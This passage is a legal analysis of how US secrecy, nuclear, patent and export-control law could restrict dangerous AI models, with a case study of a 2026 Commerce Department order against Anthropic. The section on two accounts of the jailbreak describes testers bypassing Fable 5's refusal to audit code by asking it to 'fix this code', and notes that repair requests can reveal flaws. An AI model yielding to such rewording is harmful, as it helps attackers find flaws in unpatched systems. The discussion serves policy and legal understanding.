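The Espionage Act of 1917 predates the modern classification system, and its main provisions do not require the information to be classified. Section 793 of the federal criminal code protects information "relating to the national defense". Anyone who holds such information, lawfully or not, can commit a crime by wilfully passing it to someone not entitled to receive it, and can be imprisoned for up to ten years. A person who gives it to a foreign government, intending to harm the United States or help that government, can face life imprisonment or, in limited circumstances, death.

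The Espionage Act can apply to staff without security clearances. In 2005 prosecutors charged two lobbyists who had received defence secrets from an official and passed them on. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a federal judge in Virginia ruled that the case could proceed even though the men had never held positions of trust with the government. But he required strong proof of their state of mind, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009.

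An employee who leaked the government's classified test report would face serious legal risk. Her risk is much less clear if she revealed only what her company had found on its own. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Virginia held that whether information is secret under the Espionage Act depends on what the government has done to protect it. A private company's precautions would not obviously meet that test. Prosecutors could answer that the Act is not limited to government property, and that a model able to shut down waterworks relates to national defence. No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers privately developed model weights.

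### Limits within the order

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. An official could not lawfully classify a report to hide that government testers had mishandled the weights, or to keep the results from hurting the developer's share price. The ban depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove when the report also describes real attacks.

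The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This would protect a government laboratory's general study of how models learn, but probably not its instructions for making a model attack a power station. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials must leave it unclassified.

Each classification must have a date or event that ends it. The default is ten years, and an official can choose up to 25. Agencies can seek longer protection for some material, including information that would reveal current weaknesses in infrastructure relating to national security. Even ten years is long in a field where competitors may catch up within 18 months. The order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification. The public release of an equivalent model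 would be a good reason to do so, but a leak does not automatically declassify anything.

Anyone with authorised access can challenge a classification, and the order forbids retaliation against them for doing so. According to ISOO, the agency should respond within 60 days, and the challenger can go to an interagency appeals panel if there is no answer after 120 days. Outsiders may ask for a declassification review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. A water company that has only heard rumours of the model would struggle to do that. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

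### Whether a president could widen the order

A president could rewrite the order without Congress. The ownership-or-control condition comes from executive orders rather than a statute, and goes back at least to President Reagan's order of 1982. Congress has also legislated on classification, for example in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers.

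If a president removed the condition, officials could mark private weights as classified. Government employees would have to respect the marking, and agencies could require contractors to do the same in future contracts. The order alone would not bind a company with no such contract, because an executive order cannot create a new power over private property, as the steel mill case showed.

The President's lawyers might try to fill that gap with the Espionage Act. Courts have used the classification rules to decide who is entitled to receive defence information, so a wider order could arguably make it a crime to give the model's weights to an uncleared customer. The Act's broad wording gives this argument some support. But criminal law must give people fair warning, and Congress passed specific statutes when it wanted to keep private inventions secret. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing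 AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation to classify AI research, and that such a scheme would also face a serious free speech challenge. Their view seems right for a company without government ties.

### What officials could classify in variant A

In variant A, the company consents to secrecy, but the government can still classify only information that it owns or controls. Whether an item meets that condition depends on its origin. If it does, an official must also find that disclosure would damage national security.

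| Item | Could an official classify it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights and training code | No | The company made and controls them |
| The company's own test report | Generally no | The company ran the tests for itself |
| The government's test report and threshold | Yes | The government produced them |
| Attack code that government testers obtained | Yes | It came from the government's own tests |
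| A version that the company tunes for an agency | Usually yes | The company makes it for the government |
| The agency's plans for using the model | Yes | The government produced them |

If a water company filed a FOIA request for the government's classified report on the model, the agency could refuse to confirm that the report exists, if that fact is itself classified. The developer would have to protect the weights through its own security and contracts. It could also sell the government full ownership of them, which would meet the ownership condition for classification. If it kept them, classification would not prevent it from publishing them later, though cleared staff who had read the government's report could not disclose what they had learned from it.

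## Secrecy imposed by statute: nuclear data and patent applications

Congress can make private information secret even where officials have no power to classify it, and has done so twice. The Atomic Energy Act covers knowledge about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, whoever discovers it. The Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions described in patent applications. Both laws can bar a company from disclosing work that the government neither paid for nor owns.

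### Restricted Data

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 to continue the secrecy of the wartime bomb project after the war, and replaced it with the current Act in 1954. According to Arvin Quist's history of classification, the 1946 Act was the first US statute to establish a programme to restrict the spread of information.

The Act protects what it calls Restricted Data, which means all data concerning:

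- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because the definition does not depend on who produced the data or whether any official has seen it. Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. By their account, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

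The Energy Department's rules under the Act are less strict than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the department's director of classification decides. The director can keep it secret only if they expect its release to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director weighs seven factors, including whether experts already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified, as it does under the executive order.

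Under a further rule, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that someone generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give details. In 2001 the department used this power to classify the Australian company Silex's laser method for enriching uranium. An AI developer could argue that its work is not Restricted Data until one of these officials classifies it in writing. Prosecutors could answer that the statute does not require this step. No court appears to have settled the question.

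The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule published in May, sets conditional expiry dates for many regulations, including these rules. If the department let them lapse, the Act's definition and penalties would remain, but private companies would lose the requirement of a signed decision.

### Injunctions and penalties

The government can go to court before anyone reveals Restricted Data. If officials judge that a person has broken the Atomic Energy Act or is about to, the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a judge for an order to stop the violation. The officials must support their claim with evidence.

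The criminal penalties in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the sections that follow it depend mostly on the person's state of mind.

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone communicates Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Anyone communicates Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it in either way | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
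| Anyone acquires Restricted Data | The same intent as in the first row | Life in prison |
| Officials, federal contractors, nuclear licensees or their staff give it to an unauthorised person | Reason to believe that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient has no authority to receive it | $12,500 fine |

The last offence could matter to AI companies because, in the U.S. Code, it extends to contractors of any federal agency. An engineer at a company that sells software to the Pentagon could therefore commit it without expecting any harm. None of these offences covers mere possession, so a developer that found bomb secrets in its model would not commit one by keeping the weights in storage.

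### When a model might contain Restricted Data

The test-case model probably contains no Restricted Data. An attack on a waterworks has nothing to do with nuclear weapons or nuclear material. An attack on a nuclear power station is more relevant because the definition extends to energy production, but the department's rules presume that information about civilian power reactors is unclassified. Another part of the Act protects the security arrangements of nuclear plants. Uranium enrichment is more sensitive, and the model's attack code could contain Restricted Data if it revealed the critical steps of an enrichment process.

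Zhang and Henderson distinguish between the outputs and the weights of a model with real skill in nuclear physics. An answer that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may communicate Restricted Data even if the model combined only public sources. The weights of an open-weight model might also be born secret if the public could retrieve the nuclear information from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs are born secret.

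The distinction makes good practical sense, but the statute gives it little support. The statute covers any document, model, instrument or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data", which is broad enough to include a file of weights, and a document still contains a secret when its owner locks it away. Filters seem more relevant to whether the company has communicated the secret and whether it had reason to expect harm.

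On that second question, Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own warnings could count against it. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real nuclear, chemical and biological risks. A prosecutor could use such a statement to show that the company knew of the danger. But the offence requires reason to believe that someone *will* use the data harmfully, and a company that gave warnings, ran tests and installed filters could say that it took steps to prevent that. Developers would learn to stop giving warnings if courts treated them as proof of guilt.

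Test reports are more awkward, because a report that quotes the model's correct answers about bomb design includes any secrets in those answers. A report that gives only a score probably contains none. But the developer's staff may be unable to tell which answers are correct. Energy Department rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, and officials would presumably be just as careful with a model's answers. So a company could hold a report containing nuclear secrets without knowing it. Since 2024, Anthropic has dealt with this by letting the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, test its models. Zhang and Henderson think such informal contacts may work for a handful of large laboratories, and they want published thresholds and a clear procedure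 for everyone else.

Zhang and Henderson also argue that the Act may displace state AI laws. Their example is California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from certain weapons, including nuclear ones, that their models helped to create. They say the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws, so federal law may leave states no room to regulate nuclear information.

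This claim seems too strong. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under state law. Under the U.S. Code, the Act's criminal provisions on Restricted Data also "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", though that might mean only other federal laws, such as the Espionage Act. A state rule that makes developers pay for the harm they cause would thus have a fair chance of being upheld, but a state licence to publish bomb designs would have almost none. State rules on hacking or biological weapons are outside the Act.

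### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the government used the Act's injunction power against *The Progressive*, a political monthly that planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. He and his editors thought that secrecy prevented an informed public debate about nuclear weapons. The government accepted that the science was in the public domain but objected that the article explained "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

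On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, heard both sides and temporarily barred the magazine from disclosing any Restricted Data in the article. He then granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party until the court decides the whole case. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, thought the article could help a medium-sized country get such a bomb sooner, though he did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industrial effort.

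The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the Pentagon Papers were about past events, the government had not shown convincingly how they would harm national security, and no statute had authorised an injunction against them. He also weighed the serious damage to free speech if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk that he might help bring about a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate policy.

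The information did not stay secret. Researchers for the defence found government reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Warren still refused in June to lift the injunction, and the magazine appealed. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine printed Morland's article in November (MTSU, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*).

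The case is evidence that a judge may apply the Act to a private person who had no access to secret documents. It is a weak precedent because one trial judge made a preliminary ruling that binds no other court, no appeals court reviewed his reasoning, and no jury convicted anybody. Warren also did not hold that information is punishable merely because it is born secret, since he found that publication would threaten grave harm. Nobody disputed the weapon's effects, whereas a government that wanted to suppress an AI training method would have to prove the danger as well as the need for secrecy.

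The injunction also had a practical weakness, because it bound the magazine and those acting with it but not a hobbyist who could reach much the same result on his own. This weakness would be worse for software.

### How a patent application becomes secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any subject, including radar and cryptography, but its procedure starts only when someone applies for a patent.

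1. **Filing.** The inventor files an application with the US Patent and Trademark Office. For six months after that, she may not file abroad for an invention made in the United States unless the office gives her a licence, so she cannot avoid the Act by going to a foreign patent office first.
2. **Review.** The office screens applications and shows those that might harm national security to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated defence agencies.
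3. **Order.** If an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. It then withholds the patent and does not publish the application. No judge has to approve the order.
4. **Renewal.** In peacetime an order lasts for up to one year. The office renews it for a further year whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals.
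5. **Penalties.** Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission can get up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office can also treat the invention as abandoned, which costs the applicant both the patent and any claim to compensation.
6. **Appeal.** The applicant first asks the office to rescind the order. If it refuses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
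7. **Compensation.** Once the office tells her that it would have allowed the patent but for the order, she can claim from the agency that wanted secrecy. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of the sum it considers fair, and she can sue for the rest. Courts expect proof of actual loss, which is hard to provide for an invention that she could not show to customers. (Whether the Constitution requires compensation is a separate question.)

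The Patent and Trademark Office counted just over 6,000 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2022, and the number had grown for a decade. Many cover inventions that the government paid for or owns. Private inventors without government funding also receive orders, and publicity sometimes helps get them lifted. In 1978 the office issued secrecy orders for a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. Both orders drew protests, and the government withdrew them within months.

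If a developer files no patent application, the patent office has nothing to review and cannot issue a secrecy order. Developers of dangerous models have little reason to file. A patent requires the inventor to explain the invention to the public, and the office normally publishes applications after 18 months, so a company that wants secrecy will prefer to keep a trade secret. Weights also fit patent law poorly, because it protects inventions such as machines and processes, not a list of numbers as such. A company could apply for a patent on a new training method without handing over the weights.

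If the test-case company filed such an application, an order would forbid it to disclose the method. In variant B, where the company wants to publish the model, the order might hinder the release, but only if the release would reveal the method. In variant C, where the company wants to keep using the model internally, the order would have little effect because it restricts only disclosure.

### A "born secret" rule for AI research

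Since neither statute covers most dangerous AI work, some writers want Congress to pass one that does. Mark and Scher take the Atomic Energy Act as their precedent. They present research secrecy as one of two examples of workable regulation, without claiming that it should come first. Their case depends on five premises:

1. Research can spread danger even if nobody releases a model, because it tells others how to build one.
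2. Officials can identify the dangerous research and restrict it, even when companies or universities produce it.
3. Secrecy helped to contain nuclear weapons.
4. Congress can give an agency this power by a clear statute, and no agency has it now.
5. Courts would accept a ban on publication if the government showed that it would prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

The first premise is sound, since a description of a training method may be worth more to a skilled competitor than access to the finished product. The fourth is also plausible. Mark and Scher themselves doubt the fifth. They wrote in September 2025 that AI's destructive potential had not yet been demonstrated as the bomb's had, and that speculative risks might not persuade a court. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the danger less speculative, but it was far less destructive than a nuclear explosion.

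An example from 1940 supports the third premise. At the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, scientists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The later record is less clear. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the benefits of nuclear secrecy may have been indirect, and that a bomb also requires scarce materials and large plants. Phillips and Morland both worked out designs, yet no terrorist group is known to have built a bomb. Control of uranium and plutonium probably did more to prevent that than control of information. AI developers also need scarce chips, but a thief who has a model's weights needs far fewer than the company that trained it.

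The second premise is that Congress or an agency can define the dangerous information in advance. Nuclear law has a fairly stable subject, since few ordinary products depend on the design of a warhead. In AI, a method that makes a model better at attacking control systems may also make it better at finding bugs in a bank's software. A ban on "data concerning the training of dangerous models" could cover much of the industry's daily work. If the definition depended on what a model can do, researchers might not know that a method was secret until they had trained the model and perhaps discussed the method with colleagues. A list of specific technologies can become outdated. The government's 1971 list of sensitive subjects for patent reviewers included solar cells with an efficiency above 20%, a level that ordinary rooftop panels now exceed.

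A secrecy rule also works best when few people hold the information. Szilard needed to persuade only a small circle of physicists, and even then much of the basic science was already public. In the test case, 300 people have access to the weights, and some will take their know-how to other employers. American researchers could face prison under a US statute, but the statute would not stop a laboratory abroad from finding the same method. Mark and Scher accept that enforcement would be very difficult. They cite Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty after secret military documents appeared in Discord chat rooms in 2023, and note that AI research needs far less special equipment than nuclear research.

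Finally, secrecy must reduce the risk more than it hinders defence. This is easy to believe for a hydrogen bomb, because a city cannot protect itself by studying the design. But software defenders can repair the flaws a model finds, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies and maintainers of critical software. Under a strict born-secret rule, each of those partners would have needed government permission first, and many maintainers are volunteers or live abroad. Without such permission, the waterworks in the test case could not learn which of its controllers the model can attack.

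The balance may be different for dangers that defenders cannot quickly counter. If a model produced a method for making a known virus more lethal, publishing it would help an attacker at once, while a vaccine could take months or years. A rule limited to such findings would be easier to define and to defend in court than one covering all AI research. It would still need a quick way to share the findings with people who can act on them. The Atomic Energy Act offers some guidance, because Congress revised it in 1954 to let private industry use nuclear data previously kept inside the government's programme.

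## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Officials could restrict the test-case model under the nuclear statute only if it contained nuclear secrets, and under the patent statute only if its owner applied for a patent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead used export law to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days, and lawyers still dispute its legal basis.

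### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export civilian and dual-use items. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. An item can be a physical good, software or technology. Technology means information, in any form, necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so a drawing or a spoken explanation can count.

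BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. Most unlisted items need no licence, but separate rules can require one for almost any item if the recipient or the purpose is dangerous.

The law covers more than shipments out of the country:

- **Export:** sending an item out of the United States, including electronically.
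- **Deemed export:** releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
- **Re-export:** sending an item from one foreign country to another.
- **In-country transfer:** changing the user or the use of an item within one foreign country.

A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident, refugee or asylum holder. Foreign companies and governments also count. The green-card holders among the test-case company's 60 foreign nationals are therefore not foreign persons.

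Companies usually work out from the published rules whether they need a licence. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement applies at once, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments. The agency has sent such letters to Nvidia about sales of certain chips to China. Anyone who wilfully breaks a licence requirement faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

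### The weights control that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on model weights to the list under the number 4E091. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the control initially applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

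The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed 4E091, the control on model weights, only in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as the end of that control, but it was still in the regulations when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, and the department did not use it.

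### From launch to recall and back

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public, safeguarded version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It reserved Mythos 5 itself for vetted users. Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld in April, was a different model. Some legal summaries confuse these models, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), which gives Mythos 5 as the April model.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of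 Bloomberg's report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports could be right if Lutnick named the risk but gave no facts to support it.

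The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him citing "significant progress" in the talks. More than 100 US organisations could use the model again, according to an anonymous source in ChinaTechNews (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

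HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it collects this data, it could comply with a similar order by blocking only foreign users. Such an order might therefore disrupt American customers less and meet less resistance from them.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. Both sides agree that testers found one for Fable 5, but they disagree about how dangerous it was and what happened before the letter.

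David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Reporters identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

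Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The company denies that it refused to cooperate. According to CEPA, a foreign policy institute, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. CEPA adds that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

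Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the testers' paper, gave the most detailed public description. According to CEPA's retelling, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and planted more. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed US cybersecurity, because defenders use models this way every day.

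Her description supports Anthropic's account, though Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper. It also shows a weakness in the safeguards. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could ask for a repair and learn where unpatched systems are vulnerable. Whether that amounts to a weapon depends on whether Fable 5 also wrote working attack code. The government does not appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model did.

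### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of the 2018 Act, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

Section 4817 concerns emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) suits the form of the order well because it allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export requires a licence. But it applies to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), which requires a process involving several departments and public comment. Officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the technology and whether a control would work.

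Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed this process, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In July Kessler said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. That may be correct for "is informed" letters in general, but section 4817 has its own review requirement. Officials could cite a 2018 notice in which BIS listed AI among the fields where it might identify such technologies, but the notice only asked for comments on broad categories. It does little to meet the requirement, so the first ground looks weak.

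The second ground is stronger. Section 744.22 requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is meant for military intelligence use or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because they carry an unacceptable risk of such use or diversion to it. The paragraph covers any item subject to the regulations, so BIS does not have to list the item first. BIS also does not have to follow the process in section 4817. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

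The order's breadth is harder to defend. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The phrase "specific exports" also fits poorly with an order that covers all exports to all foreign persons. Officials could answer that a narrower order would not stop diversion, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a Canadian company. This is a fair point about customers Anthropic barely knows, but it is much less convincing for a Canadian engineer who has worked at Anthropic for years. The same officer could also just as easily use an American front company.

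BIS could have written a general rule instead of sending a letter to Anthropic alone. Mayer Brown mentions 0Y521, a temporary category in the control list for items that the list does not yet cover. BIS used it in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial images. With such a rule, every developer would have known which capabilities require a licence.

### Weights, outputs and access

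Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting an item. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that could be controlled: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

He considers the weights the best fit because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff and left Fable 5's users unaffected.

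A model's outputs could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations already control. BIS controls some software and technology for breaking into computers, so detailed instructions for building such tools might qualify, while a recipe or a contract summary would not. Under this theory, the user clearly receives something. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. If outputs were the concern, a ban on all foreign users would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous outputs, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

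Only a control on access explains why the order covered all of Fable 5's foreign users, but of the three controls it has the least support in the regulations. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a company does not export software merely by letting people use it over the internet. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the BIS website when the agency sent the letter.

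Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against this theory. For people inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees the model's answer, but not its weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that calling this exchange a release is "a considerable stretch". For users abroad, officials would have to show that Anthropic sent an item out of the country, and the cloud opinions count against that.

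The government's best reply is to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to copy some of its abilities without access to the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. In September it said that it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA (2026). Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model improved through distillation. Officials could argue that if a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities from its answers, selling those answers exports the technology.

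The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of software that computers run and people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source code that programmers write, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that an answer should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

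This comparison seems right as a reading of the regulations. Another problem with the distillation argument is that copying a model through its answers takes systematic questioning on a large scale. The developer can look for and limit such questioning, whereas the order also stopped a programmer in Canada from asking a single question.

### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software that drafts court documents, employs some Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic is not a party to the case.

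According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims in its complaint that it has a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and grant a preliminary injunction. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would move ahead while it waited.

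The claim under the export statute is the strongest, for the reasons above. Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency powers statute protects from some controls. That protection seems less useful because both grounds in Lutnick's letter came from export law.

A week after Legion sued, the department lifted the order, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims since. The government can argue that nothing is left to decide, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), it must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume the conduct. Kessler's testimony would help Legion on this point. According to S&P Global, he warned that the agency could restrict the spread of models whose developers skip the review process in the June executive order. Legion would still face another obstacle, because the 2018 Act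 exempts export decisions from ordinary court review.

### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. The text published by the U.S. Congress defines remote access as access by a foreign person through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Read literally, this would cover a foreign engineer in California who uses a server in Virginia.

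Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the bill as evidence that BIS currently lacks this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency may already have. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS supported the bill, which makes it harder for the agency to say that the bill was unnecessary. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

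The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted on remote computing without waiting for Congress. Its rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Exporters need a licence to export or transfer these items if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. Operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

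The rule affects access to AI models only indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it covers computing power that a data centre uses to train or supply models for the restricted companies. In the test case, the chips are in Virginia and nobody is exporting them, so the rule would not restrict the company's use of its model. The rule also deleted 4E091, the only listed control written for model weights.

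Both sides of the Legion dispute could use the rule. In it, BIS treats a remote service as something it may regulate, which WilmerHale considers an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. But BIS did so by attaching conditions to exports of physical chips. The rule does not go as far as the June order, which would require every use of American software over the internet to count as an export.

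### Applying export law to internal use

Suppose that in variant C, where the government wants to end the test-case company's internal use of its model, BIS sends the company a letter like the one Anthropic received.

The government's argument about the weights is stronger for a secret model than it was for Fable 5. The model has no public users, so officials can focus on the staff who can open or copy the weights, and do not need to show that answering a customer's question is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects the access theory but accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The company also could not rely on the exclusion for published software and technology, since it has published nothing. The risk of diversion is easier to explain too, because one stolen copy would give a foreign intelligence service the whole model without its safeguards.

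A letter could therefore bar the 60 foreign employees, except those with green cards or other protected status, from accessing the weights until BIS grants a licence. The company would have to end those employees' access to the storage systems and take them off any training work that exposes the files. It should also check whether foreign engineers at the company that owns the servers can see the weights in readable form, because that could be a deemed export too.

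Giving the weights to a foreign employee counts as an export to that employee's country, even if it happens in Virginia. Section 744.22 covers exports to China, so it would apply if the employee were a Chinese citizen. It does not cover Germany, so for a German employee BIS would need to show a real risk that the weights would travel onward. Staff who only type requests into an internal chat window are in much the same position as Fable 5's users. The company could argue that they receive no technology, but it would probably exclude them as well because of the criminal penalties at stake.

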